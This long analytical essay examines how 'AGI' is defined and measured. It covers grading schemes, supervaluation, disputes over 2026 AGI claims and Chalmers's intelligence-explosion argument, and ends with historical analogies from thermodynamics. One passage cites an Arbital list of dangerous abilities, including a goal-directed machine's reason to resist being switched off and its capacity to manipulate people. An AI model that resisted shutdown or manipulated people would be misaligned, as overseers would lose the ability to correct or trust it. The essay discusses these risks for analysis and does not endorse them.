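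A test can also lose its value once someone finds an unexpected way to pass it. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues thought that anyone who built a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect, and in 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good still thought that a grandmaster program would bring machines "within an ace" of ultra-intelligence. Engineers built programs that beat grandmasters and could do nothing else. Muehlhauser says that in the 1960s he might have made the same mistake about driving, which Google's engineers made easier by mapping almost every road in the country in advance.

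Muehlhauser preferred the employment test, though he expected to replace it within twenty years. To make it more exact, he suggested listing economically important jobs and setting an exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American lorry driver's licence. He admitted that this test is a little unfair, because probably no person could pass all the exams. But it is more fruitful than the coffee test, because machines that could do most jobs would probably change wages and employment a great deal, while a robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen might have few other uses.

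### Grades and percentages

All four tests have a pass mark, so they give little information about a machine that falls just short of it or far exceeds it. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grades instead. A system is "emerging" if it matches an unskilled person or does somewhat better. It is "competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. A second scale separates narrow systems from general ones. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the table of grades, in which the chess computer Deep Blue is a narrow virtuoso.

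Morris and colleagues grade systems by what they can do rather than how they do it, partly because researchers still understand so little about their inner workings. They would reconsider if that understanding improved, as people should with a working definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who think generality also comes in degrees and propose five levels of it. The top grade on the performance scale, "superhuman", doesn't distinguish a machine slightly better than the best human from one vastly better. The machine in the example claim would need a superhuman grade in only one narrow field.

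*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed from a century of research on how scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 percentage points, and a score of 100% means AGI.

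| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. One is to judge whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Another is a question about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which tests whether the model can detect that no such campaign took place.

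According to Aguilera Briones, this approach has an advantage over definitions made up for machines, because psychologists fixed the list of abilities beforehand and nobody can quietly drop the ones a favoured system lacks. However, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch. They wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs.

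Their equal weights are easier to criticize. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system could earn 9 points for responding quickly yet remember nothing new from one session to the next, and doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to adding up the points. Multiplying GPT-5's ten scores together and taking the tenth root, for example, would lower its total from 57 to 0, because it scored 0 for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights would be reasonable and that a single number can mislead, so they recommend publishing all ten scores.

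Hendrycks and colleagues also give no credit for what they call "capability contortions". A model that can't store memories may keep a long record of past work in view, and one that recalls facts badly may look them up. They think these workarounds create an illusion of general ability. A man with amnesia who kept a very good diary would still have amnesia, but he might be able to do his job. A test of what a machine can do should therefore allow such workarounds, while the separate scores may help an engineer who wants to know why it fails at work that takes weeks.

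Google DeepMind has since moved toward a similar approach. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) supplements the earlier levels with a list of the mental abilities an AGI should be able to match.

### Dropping the word "intelligent"

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict how much work machines will take over, so they separately define several other kinds of AI, any of which might arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could design and produce a germ capable of causing a pandemic. "Recursive AI" could do all AI research by itself and produce markedly better systems, so it closely resembles the machine in the example claim.

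*Advanced agent properties*, a page on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material, takes this approach further by listing abilities that would make a machine powerful enough to affect the course of events or to need new safety methods. They include learning subjects that nobody built into the machine, understanding people well enough to manipulate them, and devising plans that nobody foresaw. As in Yudkowsky and Soares's forest-fire comparison, the focus is on what the machine does, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

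Each item on the list comes with a claim about what would follow from it. For example, a machine would have a reason to resist being switched off if it both knew that it is a computer with an off switch and chose actions in many domains by working backwards from its goals. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can study the other's work and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. A machine that could combine knowledge in this way might connect facts about its hardware, the internet and its programmers.

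Some thresholds on the list, such as a machine knowing that it has an off switch, have nothing to do with the human level, but others depend on it. For example, a machine becomes "cognitively uncontainable" in some field when people can no longer imagine all the options it might consider, so whether it has reached that threshold depends on people's abilities as well as the machine's.

By Carnap's standards the list is fruitful, since its purpose is to predict which abilities lead to which dangers. It isn't exact, because Arbital offers no neat definition of "advanced", and "well enough to manipulate us" could mean selling someone a used car or starting a war. General intelligence is still on the list, but now as a possible cause of the other abilities, since a machine that can learn almost anything could acquire many of them without anyone intending it. A critic who thinks general intelligence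 doesn't exist can remove it from the list and still ask whether a particular machine can manipulate people.

### How thermometers improved

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman held that a concept means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it, a doctrine called operationalism. A surveyor measures a field with a tape and an astronomer measures the distance to a star with light, so strictly they have two concepts of length. On this view, the coffee test and the employment test would also define two separate concepts of intelligence. Nobody could say that one test measured intelligence better than the other, or that a machine had passed by a trick, because intelligence would mean only passing the test.

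Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how people learned to measure temperature before they had a settled theory of it. Early experimenters couldn't check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms without already having a thermometer they trusted. They started from touch, and came to place some trust in instruments whose liquid generally rose when things felt hotter. They then used those instruments to correct their sensations. For example, a deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes.

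Thermometers with different liquids also disagreed, even when their makers had marked the same freezing and boiling points on them. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to choose between them without relying on a theory of heat, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied the density of the air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature independently of any particular substance, and physicists used his definition to correct the air thermometer. If "temperature" had meant only the reading on a mercury thermometer, Regnault couldn't have found anything wrong with mercury.

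People who measure AI could copy Regnault by checking whether two tests of the same ability rank models in the same order, but first they have to say which ability they mean. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, more than half of which used a disputed definition or none. Almost half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) observes that when the theory behind a test is weak, results that don't fit the theory may count against the theory rather than the test.

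Better measurement may also split one concept into two. In the 18th century Joseph Black noticed that melting ice takes in heat without getting any warmer, so heat and temperature had to be different things. "Intelligence" may split similarly, perhaps into the skills a system has and its efficiency at acquiring more. It may not turn out as neatly as temperature did, because Regnault was lucky that air thermometers agreed so well.

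### Choosing a definition and choosing values

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that a definition of AGI can't be morally or politically neutral. They class intelligence as a "thick" concept, like health, which both describes and evaluates. Whoever defines it has to decide which abilities are worth having. By contrast, few people had moral or political reasons to care whether air made a better thermometer than mercury.

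OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out unpaid work. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Morris and colleagues count other kinds of value as well as money but exclude physical tasks, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticize them for not explaining why. The coffee test includes physical tasks, so a highly intelligent machine without arms would fail it.

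Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that companies and researchers present such choices as technical decisions, when the people the technology will affect should have a say in them. They don't regard the choices themselves as mistakes. Their objection is a good reason to state openly why a definition includes what it does, but it doesn't make statements that use the definition a matter of opinion. A government's choice of poverty line depends partly on its values, but once it has chosen the line, a claim about how many households fall below it is either true or false.

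The word "improvement" makes the example claim depend on values. One person may want AI to become cheaper and another may want it to make fewer mistakes, so they could watch the same laboratory for a year and disagree about how much AI had improved. If they agreed to measure a model's running cost and error rate separately, they could still disagree about which matters more, but they would have no reason to disagree about whether a new machine researcher had made either measure fall faster.

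## Do the arguments depend on a vague word?

Most people who argue about AGI don't say which definition they are using, so the word stays vague. A vague word has borderline cases that nobody could settle by learning more about them. "Bald" is vague because some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs they have.

Equivocation is a different fault from vagueness. It means using a word in one sense in a premise and in another sense later in the same argument. For example, a driver equivocates if he sees a sign reading "fine for parking" and concludes that parking is fine. Equivocation can make an argument invalid, meaning that its premises could all be true and its conclusion false. Vagueness alone can't do this. "Every bald man needs a hat in strong sun, and Tom is bald, so Tom needs a hat in strong sun" is valid wherever you draw the line between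 bald and not bald.

Vague words do make equivocation harder to notice, since a speaker can change the standard without changing the word. Suppose tall people hit their heads on a certain doorway, and Tom is tall for a jockey. Nobody would conclude that Tom will hit his head. But if the speaker leaves out "for a jockey", the same argument looks sound.

### True on every sharpening

Supervaluation is a way of reasoning exactly with vague words. Bas van Fraassen introduced it in 1966 to deal with names that refer to nothing, such as "Vulcan", and Kit Fine applied it to vagueness in 1975. It starts from sharpenings, which are the admissible ways of making a vague term exact. One sharpening of "bald" might be "having fewer than 10,000 hairs on one's head" and another "having fewer than 20,000". A limit of a million isn't admissible, because it would make everybody bald. A statement is then

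- true if it is true on every sharpening
- false if it is false on every sharpening
- unsettled if it is true on some and false on others.

It is true that a man with no hair is bald, but unsettled whether a man with 15,000 hairs is.

Any argument that is valid when its words are exact stays valid when they are vague. If the premises are true however the words are made exact, then so is the conclusion. But this works only if each word keeps the same exact meaning throughout the argument. A speaker who equivocates checks the first premise with one meaning and the second with another, and perhaps no single meaning makes both true.

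The same method can sort claims about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. But other people have published definitions, and each can serve as a sharpening.

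*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), starts from the idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues requires the abilities of a well-educated adult. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Huang defined AGI in March as the ability to create a $1 billion company, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

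| Sharpening of "AGI" | "AGI has arrived" | "Astra is nearer to AGI than Deep Blue was" | "A pocket calculator is AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all human cognitive tasks (Chen and colleagues) | True | True | False |
| Abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | False | True | False |
| Learns any human skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | Not shown | True | False |
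| Can create a $1 billion company (Huang, in March) | Not shown | True | False |
| **Result** | Unsettled | True | False |

People could dispute the evidence behind the entries in the first column. Chen and colleagues had already concluded in February that earlier models met their definition. The "False" below it is based on the economist Basil Halperin's comment to Roytburg that, by the well-educated-adult standard, "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI".

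On ARC Prize's own test, a set of unfamiliar games with no instructions, Astra scored 62.7 per cent under standard conditions and 99.9 per cent when the testers let it keep a hidden record of its reasoning between moves. With that record, it also finished 96 per cent of the levels in fewer moves than the median person. ARC Prize still said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is much messier. The analyst Gil Luria called the company "a hypothetical" until someone builds one.

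The two missing verdicts don't affect the result, because one "True" and one "False" are enough to leave a statement unsettled. An unsettled statement is different from an unknown one. Letting Astra try to build a billion-dollar company could show whether it can, but whether AGI has arrived would remain unsettled as long as the first two definitions disagreed.

One weakness of supervaluation is that people can also disagree about which sharpenings are admissible. If Chen and colleagues' use of "AGI" is inadmissible, their row must be removed, and the first column no longer contains a "True". Timothy Williamson defends a rival theory, on which vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. He would say that "AGI has arrived" is already true or false, even if no one can ever know which. On either theory, the vagueness of "AGI" doesn't make an argument invalid.

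### Facts and words in the dispute

Chen and colleagues accept that the term is vague. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", but they think people can still recognise clear cases, such as a human, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't. They infer general intelligence from behaviour, as people do with each other. Erika Johnson, describing the article for the University of California, says they sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation, the second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They argue that leading models have reached the first two, and that very few people reach the third.

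In *AI and the human mind*, one of the replies published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that language models are less mysterious than people, because engineers know that the models work by predicting the next fragment of text. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain their behaviour without mentioning intelligence. On this view, showing that a machine is intelligent would require evidence that its known mechanism can't fully explain what it does.

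Under this standard, something counts as intelligent only while we can't explain what it does. But if neuroscientists one day explained everything people do, people would still be intelligent. Vannacci could answer that humans are a special case because the concept comes from them. In that case, he and Chen and colleagues disagree about what the word covers, and no discovery about language models would settle that.

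The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a similar point in the comments collected by Daily Nous. He says an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible question could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. He concludes that intelligence depends on both a system's answers and how it produces them. Two people could agree about what Astra does and how it does it, and still disagree about whether Maudlin is right.

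In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus raise objections of both kinds. Their complaint about the word is that Chen and colleagues redefine AGI, which originally meant robust and flexible competence under new conditions. They also make a claim about the world, that models do well on benchmarks and then fail in real situations that differ only slightly from the test. This could be true of one model and false of its successor. They cite medical tests in which models still gave correct answers after the testers removed key information, but became unreliable after other small changes. Those tests are older than Astra, so someone would have to repeat them to find out whether the criticism still holds.

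Another commenter at Daily Nous, Will Conner, accuses Chen and colleagues of equivocating. To show that a machine doesn't need a body, they say that people would call a bodiless alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Conner replies that people might call the alien intelligent without calling it *generally* intelligent, which is what Chen and colleagues need to show. If we replace the word with the article's own definition, the claim becomes that people would accept that the alien could do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. This is believable if "cognitive tasks" excludes catching a ball or threading a needle, but much less so if it includes them. So the argument may be repairable, but only if the tasks that count are specified first.

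Some of the September dispute was plainly about facts. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if testers didn't find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Anyone with access to Astra could test this prediction by giving it and an eight-year-old the same tasks.

Other disagreements may only be about what a word means. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis expects AGI in two or three years, while Brockman believes it is already here. In April Hassabis listed what he thought was still missing, including continual learning from experience and more reliable reasoning. If Brockman agrees that Astra lacks these abilities but doesn't think AGI requires them, the two men disagree only about the meaning of "AGI". They would disagree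 about the facts if only one of them expected Astra to learn a new job by doing it for a month.

People can also change the standard without noticing. Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the definition based on a well-educated adult, drew up a list of ten requirements with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. According to Roytburg, the list was meant to make that definition more concrete, but one requirement is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Forrester complains that several items on the list look more like superintelligence than AGI. A machine that couldn't write such a screenplay might still match a well-educated adult, so its failure wouldn't rule out AGI under Marcus's original definition.

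Information Age reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" and also said that it was "sort of" here. These remarks can be reconciled because vague words have borderline cases. If someone asks whether a man with 15,000 hairs is bald, "sort of" is a reasonable answer.

### Why the word was more useful in 2005

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that the term "AGI" grew less useful as AI improved. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud", meaning that it covers a range of related ideas, none of them central. In the early 2000s, each AI program could do only one thing, such as filter spam, and none came close to meeting any definition of AGI. People could use the term for something much more capable, and it didn't matter that they imagined slightly different things. The best systems now meet some definitions and fall well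 short of others.

In terms of supervaluation, "AGI has arrived" was false in 2005 on every sharpening, or way of making "AGI" precise. It became unsettled because machines improved unevenly and met some definitions long before others. Similarly, parents can tell a toddler that she may have a motorbike when she is grown up without fixing an age, but they will have to be more specific when she is seventeen.

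Toner thinks the term "AGI" had stopped being useful by late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was clearly general in some sense but far below human level in most ways. Soon afterwards, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compared the new models to ENIAC, a slow, unreliable 1945 computer that could run many kinds of program. By this comparison, the models were already general and only their quality had to improve. Toner worries that one person may now use "AGI" to mean a chatbot that can use tools, while another means a machine that could run civilisation without people.

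She recommends naming the particular milestone that would change things and explaining why it would. Her examples include AI that does all AI research and AI that no longer needs people because it can supply its own energy and chips. She thinks "superintelligence" is just as fuzzy as "AGI" but still useful, because today's systems are further from it. If she is right about "AGI", "superintelligence" will also become less useful as machines get closer to it.

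On a more pessimistic view, better definitions would not end the argument. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts such as democracy and art "essentially contested". He imagined a sport in which the champions are the team that plays best, but no rule defines "best". Some supporters admire speed and others admire strategy, so each group can sincerely claim that its team are the true champions. They could all watch the same matches and still disagree, because calling a team the champions also praises the way it plays.

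Aguilera Briones argues that "AGI" partly fits Gallie's description. People use the term to praise as well as describe, it combines many abilities, and rival groups apply it in ways that suit them. Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a shared original example. The human mind is an obvious candidate, but Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets this condition. His argument depends only on the prediction that evidence about what machines can do won't end the disagreement by itself.

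He also tests a claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he finds that the claim holds under definitions based on performance. It fails under three other kinds of definition, including those based on how efficiently a system learns, and is undecided under economic ones. He did all the scoring himself, so others might get different results, but they would have to change many of his verdicts for the claim to hold under every kind of definition.

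The prediction about continuing disagreement seems right for now, but it may not always hold. If a machine could one day do everything that every definition requires, "AGI has arrived" would be true under all of them, and people who still objected would need a new definition. The vagueness does most harm when something depends on the word itself. Pei Wang, who had answered Kruel's questions years earlier, said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that no single regulation could fit all the definitions of AGI. A law that applied to "AGI" without defining it would lead to legal disputes about what the term covers, but an argument about what machines will do can use another word.

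### How to take a word away

In a 2016 talk, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski included "wooly definitions" in his case against worrying about superintelligence. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published in 2017, paraphrases the charge like this. Someone argues that A implies B and B implies C, and both steps seem obvious, so we accept that A implies C. But "B" meant something different in each step. Cegłowski is describing equivocation, and if he is right, the arguments are invalid.

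MIRI agrees that a lot of poor writing about the future makes this mistake, but knows of no case in the work of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book made superintelligence a widely discussed subject. It accepts that the best arguments contain vague terms, but says this is different from depending on ambiguous ones. It adds that paraphrasing expressions like "general intelligence" doesn't change the debate much, which anyone can test by trying it.

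Yudkowsky named the method after the party game Taboo, in which a player might have to get a partner to say "baseball" without using words like "bat" or "pitch". *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* explains it using the old question of whether a tree that falls with nobody around makes a sound. One man says yes because the tree makes the air vibrate, and another says no because nobody hears it. When they stop using the word "sound", they find they agree that the air vibrates and that nobody hears anything, so they have nothing left to dispute.

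The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a similar test in 2011 for whether a disagreement is merely verbal. The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence that they understand in the same way but that only one of them accepts. If they find one that matters to the original dispute, they disagree about more than the word.

The test can also show that a speaker had nothing definite in mind. Steven Pinker, a psychologist, complains that some definitions of AGI, such as "smarter than humans in every way", are circular because they leave "smarter" unexplained. A speaker who can't replace "smarter" is in the same position as the woman whose car had a lot of glim. Pinker offers his own replacement for "intelligence", the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment.

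Müller charges that the standard argument for danger from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. But both premises can be read in the narrower sense, skill at finding means to an end. The first is then that people may lose control of a machine with far more of this skill than they have, and the second is that any amount of this skill can go with any goal. Neither is obviously false, so the argument can be made using only one sense of the word. Müller could still say that nothing could acquire so much skill without also learning to question its goals, but that would be a claim about minds, and someone could deny it without misusing a word.

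### Chalmers's argument without "intelligence"

Chalmers also wrote the most careful version of the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) it has three premises:

1. Before long there will be a machine at least as intelligent as the average human.
2. If there is one, then soon afterwards there will be a machine more intelligent than any human.
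3. If there is one of those, then soon afterwards there will be a machine far more intelligent than any human.

It follows that there will be a machine far more intelligent than any human. Chalmers uses "far more" to mean at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon afterwards" means within decades. Each premise also assumes that no obstacle, such as a war or a decision to stop, gets in the way.

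If we replace "intelligence" with "ability to design AI systems", the first premise becomes almost worthless. The average human can't design an AI system at all, so nearly any machine would satisfy it. The argument needs a premise about the best human researchers instead. That premise is harder to satisfy but also clearer, since judges could compare a machine's research with theirs. Part of Chalmers's support for the original premise still applies. He argued that engineers could in principle copy a human brain in software, and that brain could be a leading AI researcher's.

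The second premise is now that if a machine is as good as the best researchers at designing AI, there will soon be a better one. Chalmers supports the original premise by arguing that people will probably build such a machine by a method they can extend. Engineers can often improve a model by training it for longer or on better data, whereas parents can't have a cleverer child by trying harder. A copied brain might be harder to improve, because someone could copy it without understanding it. But if engineers train a machine to the level of the best researchers, there is no obvious reason why progress should stop exactly there, and chess programs kept improving after they reached the level of the best grandmasters.

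The third premise needs the most support. Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. A critic can object that a machine might improve greatly at languages and law without getting any better at designing AI. Replacing "intelligence" with "ability to design AI" removes that objection, because the premise then concerns only machines that get better at designing AI. But it leaves open whether a machine that is 10 per cent better than people at designing AI can design a successor 10 per cent better than itself.

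Suppose that it can, and that every later machine can do the same. If the first machine's ability is a₀ and each machine improves on the last by a fraction δ, then after n rounds

aₙ = a₀ × (1 + δ)ⁿ

If δ is 10 per cent, the machines are more than ten times as good as the first after 25 rounds. But if each gain is half the previous one (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), they never get more than about 21 per cent better than the first, however many rounds there are. Chalmers recognised diminishing returns as a possible obstacle, but thought that small increases in ability were more likely to bring large gains. He pointed out that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person designed nothing of importance.

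David Thorstad replies to this part of the argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that evidence about people like Turing concerns abilities near the human level, and can't show that the gains would continue far above it. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists have found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because companies kept adding researchers. Better machines would also add to the research effort, so the outcome depends on whether their abilities grow faster than the problems get harder.

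Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is an even stronger objection to the idea of a rapid intelligence explosion. If half the time it takes to improve AI is spent waiting for experiments to finish, a machine that did everything else instantly would only double the speed of progress. Machines might find ways to make progress with fewer experiments, but those who predict a rapid explosion have to show that machines could keep reducing the number needed.

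He also argues that huge increases in computing power have brought much smaller gains in performance, for example in chess. But how small those gains look depends on the measure. A steady rise in a chess player's Elo rating looks modest, but every extra 400 points multiplies the player's odds against a given opponent by ten. The phrase "10 per cent better at designing AI" is similarly unclear because there is no agreed scale for that ability. One solution would be to measure how long a machine takes to achieve some fixed improvement. The dispute between Thorstad and Chalmers isn't about a word, because they could accept the same scale and still disagree about how AI would progress on it.

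After the replacement, the conclusion is only that there will be a machine far better than people at designing AI. It doesn't cover medicine, persuasion or war. In the original argument, the word "intelligence" made it easy to move from skill at designing AI to skill at everything else, which is the kind of move Cegłowski warned about. Chalmers saw this gap himself, and in a section of his paper that does without the notion of intelligence, he adds the premise that as the self-improving ability grows, some other ability must grow with it.

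The added premise is more believable for some abilities than for others. A machine that was brilliant at designing AI could probably design one that was brilliant at mathematics, because a computer can check many proofs quickly and the new machine could practise on them. Designing one that was brilliant at medicine might be harder, because a drug trial can take years. So MIRI was largely right that the argument still works when paraphrased, but anyone who predicts superintelligence then has to defend one more step, perhaps separately for each field.

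The claim that AI would improve faster if a machine were better at AI research than the best human researchers doesn't depend on this step or on a long series of gains. If good ideas are getting harder to find, they are getting harder for human researchers too, and a better researcher should still find the next one sooner. Thorstad's objections are reasons to expect a smaller speed-up or one that fades, but they don't show there would be none.

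## How reliable is reasoning about things not yet understood?

Even if claims about advanced AI are true or false, and the arguments for them use words consistently, a critic can still say that nobody can know which claims are true until general intelligence is understood. But people have often reasoned about things they didn't understand. In the 19th century, two men reasoned about heat while each was wrong about something basic. One reached a conclusion that engineers still use, and the other got an answer that was off by a factor of more than ten.

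### The best possible engine

By 1824 steam engines were draining mines and driving ships, but the French engineer Sadi Carnot complained that people still improved them almost by chance. In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, he asked whether there was a limit to how good an engine could get, and whether air or alcohol vapour might work better than steam. He wrongly assumed that heat was caloric, a fluid that nobody could create or destroy. He thought caloric did work as it passed from a hot furnace to a cold condenser, much as water turns a mill wheel as it flows downhill, and that all of it reached the condenser. Heat is a form of energy, and an engine turns some of it into work.

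Carnot wanted a principle that covered every possible heat engine, so he studied the production of motion "independently of any mechanism or any particular agent". He imagined an ideal engine that wasted nothing and could run backwards, using work to move heat from a cold body to a hot one, as a refrigerator does. Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, points out that the idea contradicts itself, since such an engine would have to be in perfect balance and changing at the same time, but Carnot still got a true result from it.

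Suppose the ideal engine produces 27 units of work from every 100 units of heat, and somebody claims to have an engine that produces 30. The new engine could use 27 of its 30 units to drive the ideal one backwards, which would return all 100 units of heat to the furnace. That would leave 3 units of work over. Carnot thought that everything else would be back where it started, so the 3 units would have come from nothing. He took this kind of perpetual motion to be impossible and concluded that no engine could beat the ideal one. Nor could one ideal engine beat another between the same temperatures, whatever substance it used, because the better one could drive the worse one backwards. The limit therefore depends only on the two temperatures. Later physicists expressed it as

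best possible efficiency = 1 − T_c/T_h

where efficiency is the share of the heat that becomes work, and T_c and T_h are the temperatures of the cold and hot bodies in kelvin, which count up from absolute zero. Between boiling water at 373 K and melting ice at 273 K, the limit is about 27 per cent.

Carnot's proof doesn't quite work without caloric. If heat can turn into work, the new engine delivers only 70 units to the condenser, while the ideal engine running backwards takes 73 out. The 3 units of extra work would come from cooling the condenser, so no energy would be created. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson repaired the proof with a different premise, that no engine can run just by cooling a single body. If one could, a ship could cross the Atlantic without fuel by taking heat from the sea. *Sadi Carnot’s Réflexions and the foundation of thermodynamics* (Salvi and Schettino,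 2019) reports that Clausius thought the new theory of heat contradicted only Carnot's additional claim that "no heat is lost". The result depended on the premises that an ideal engine can run backwards and that nobody gets work for free, and both survived the change of theory.

Carnot's more detailed results were less reliable. He argued correctly that heat does more work in falling by one degree near freezing than near boiling, but Salvi and Schettino note that he relied on the conservation of caloric and on faulty measurements of gases. His figures for steam give a difference of 16 per cent, while the modern formula gives 36 per cent. Part of the error came from his estimate that evaporating a kilogram of water at 1°C takes 650 units of heat, when it takes 597.

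### The age of the Earth

Thomson, who later became Lord Kelvin, also used heat to date the Earth. Miners knew that rock gets hotter with depth, by roughly 1°F for every 50 feet, so the planet must be losing heat. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), Kelvin supposed that it had begun as a uniformly hot solid and had cooled ever since by conduction, in which heat spreads through a material that stays where it is. A loaf fresh from the oven soon has a cool crust with very hot bread just beneath it, but an hour later the temperature rises much more gently towards the middle. The slope of the temperature near the surface therefore shows how long the loaf has been cooling. For the Earth,

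t = V² / (πκG²)

where t is the time since cooling began, V is how much hotter the rock was at first than the surface is now, G is how fast the temperature rises with depth, and κ is how readily heat spreads through rock. Kelvin used 7,000°F for V, 1/50 of a degree per foot for G and 400 square feet a year for κ, which gives just under 100 million years. He admitted that he knew little about how rock behaves at high temperatures, so he widened his estimate to between 20 and 400 million years.

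The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin's arithmetic was correct, but his method gives only 24 to 96 million years even with today's best figures, according to American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007). His range allowed for errors in the formula's inputs, but not for the formula describing the wrong kind of planet. He also took comfort from a separate calculation, which showed that the Sun could not have shone at its present rate for more than 100 million years. That was wrong too, because nobody had yet discovered nuclear fusion. By 1895 he had cut his estimate for the Earth to about 24 million years, as *On the Age of the World* reported at the time.

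John Perry, one of Kelvin's former assistants, wrote to *Nature* that year. He said it was hopeless to look for a mistake in Kelvin's calculation and questioned the assumptions instead. If heat moved more easily deep in the Earth than near the surface, the interior would keep warming the crust from below, and the rock in mines could stay hot for far longer than Kelvin thought. Perry calculated that with a solid crust 50 kilometres thick over a well-stirred fluid, the measured temperatures would fit any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

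In a letter that Scientific American printed as *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin replied that experiments gave no reason to think hot rock conducts heat better. This dealt with one way heat might move faster in the interior, but Perry had also suggested that the rock itself might flow. Kelvin thought the Earth was too rigid for that, since the tides showed it was as stiff as steel. Perry answered that rock might be stiff from day to day and still flow over a billion years. Kelvin should have found this easy to accept, because he liked to demonstrate the same behaviour with shoemaker's wax. The wax seemed solid, but bullets placed on top sank to the bottom within a year.

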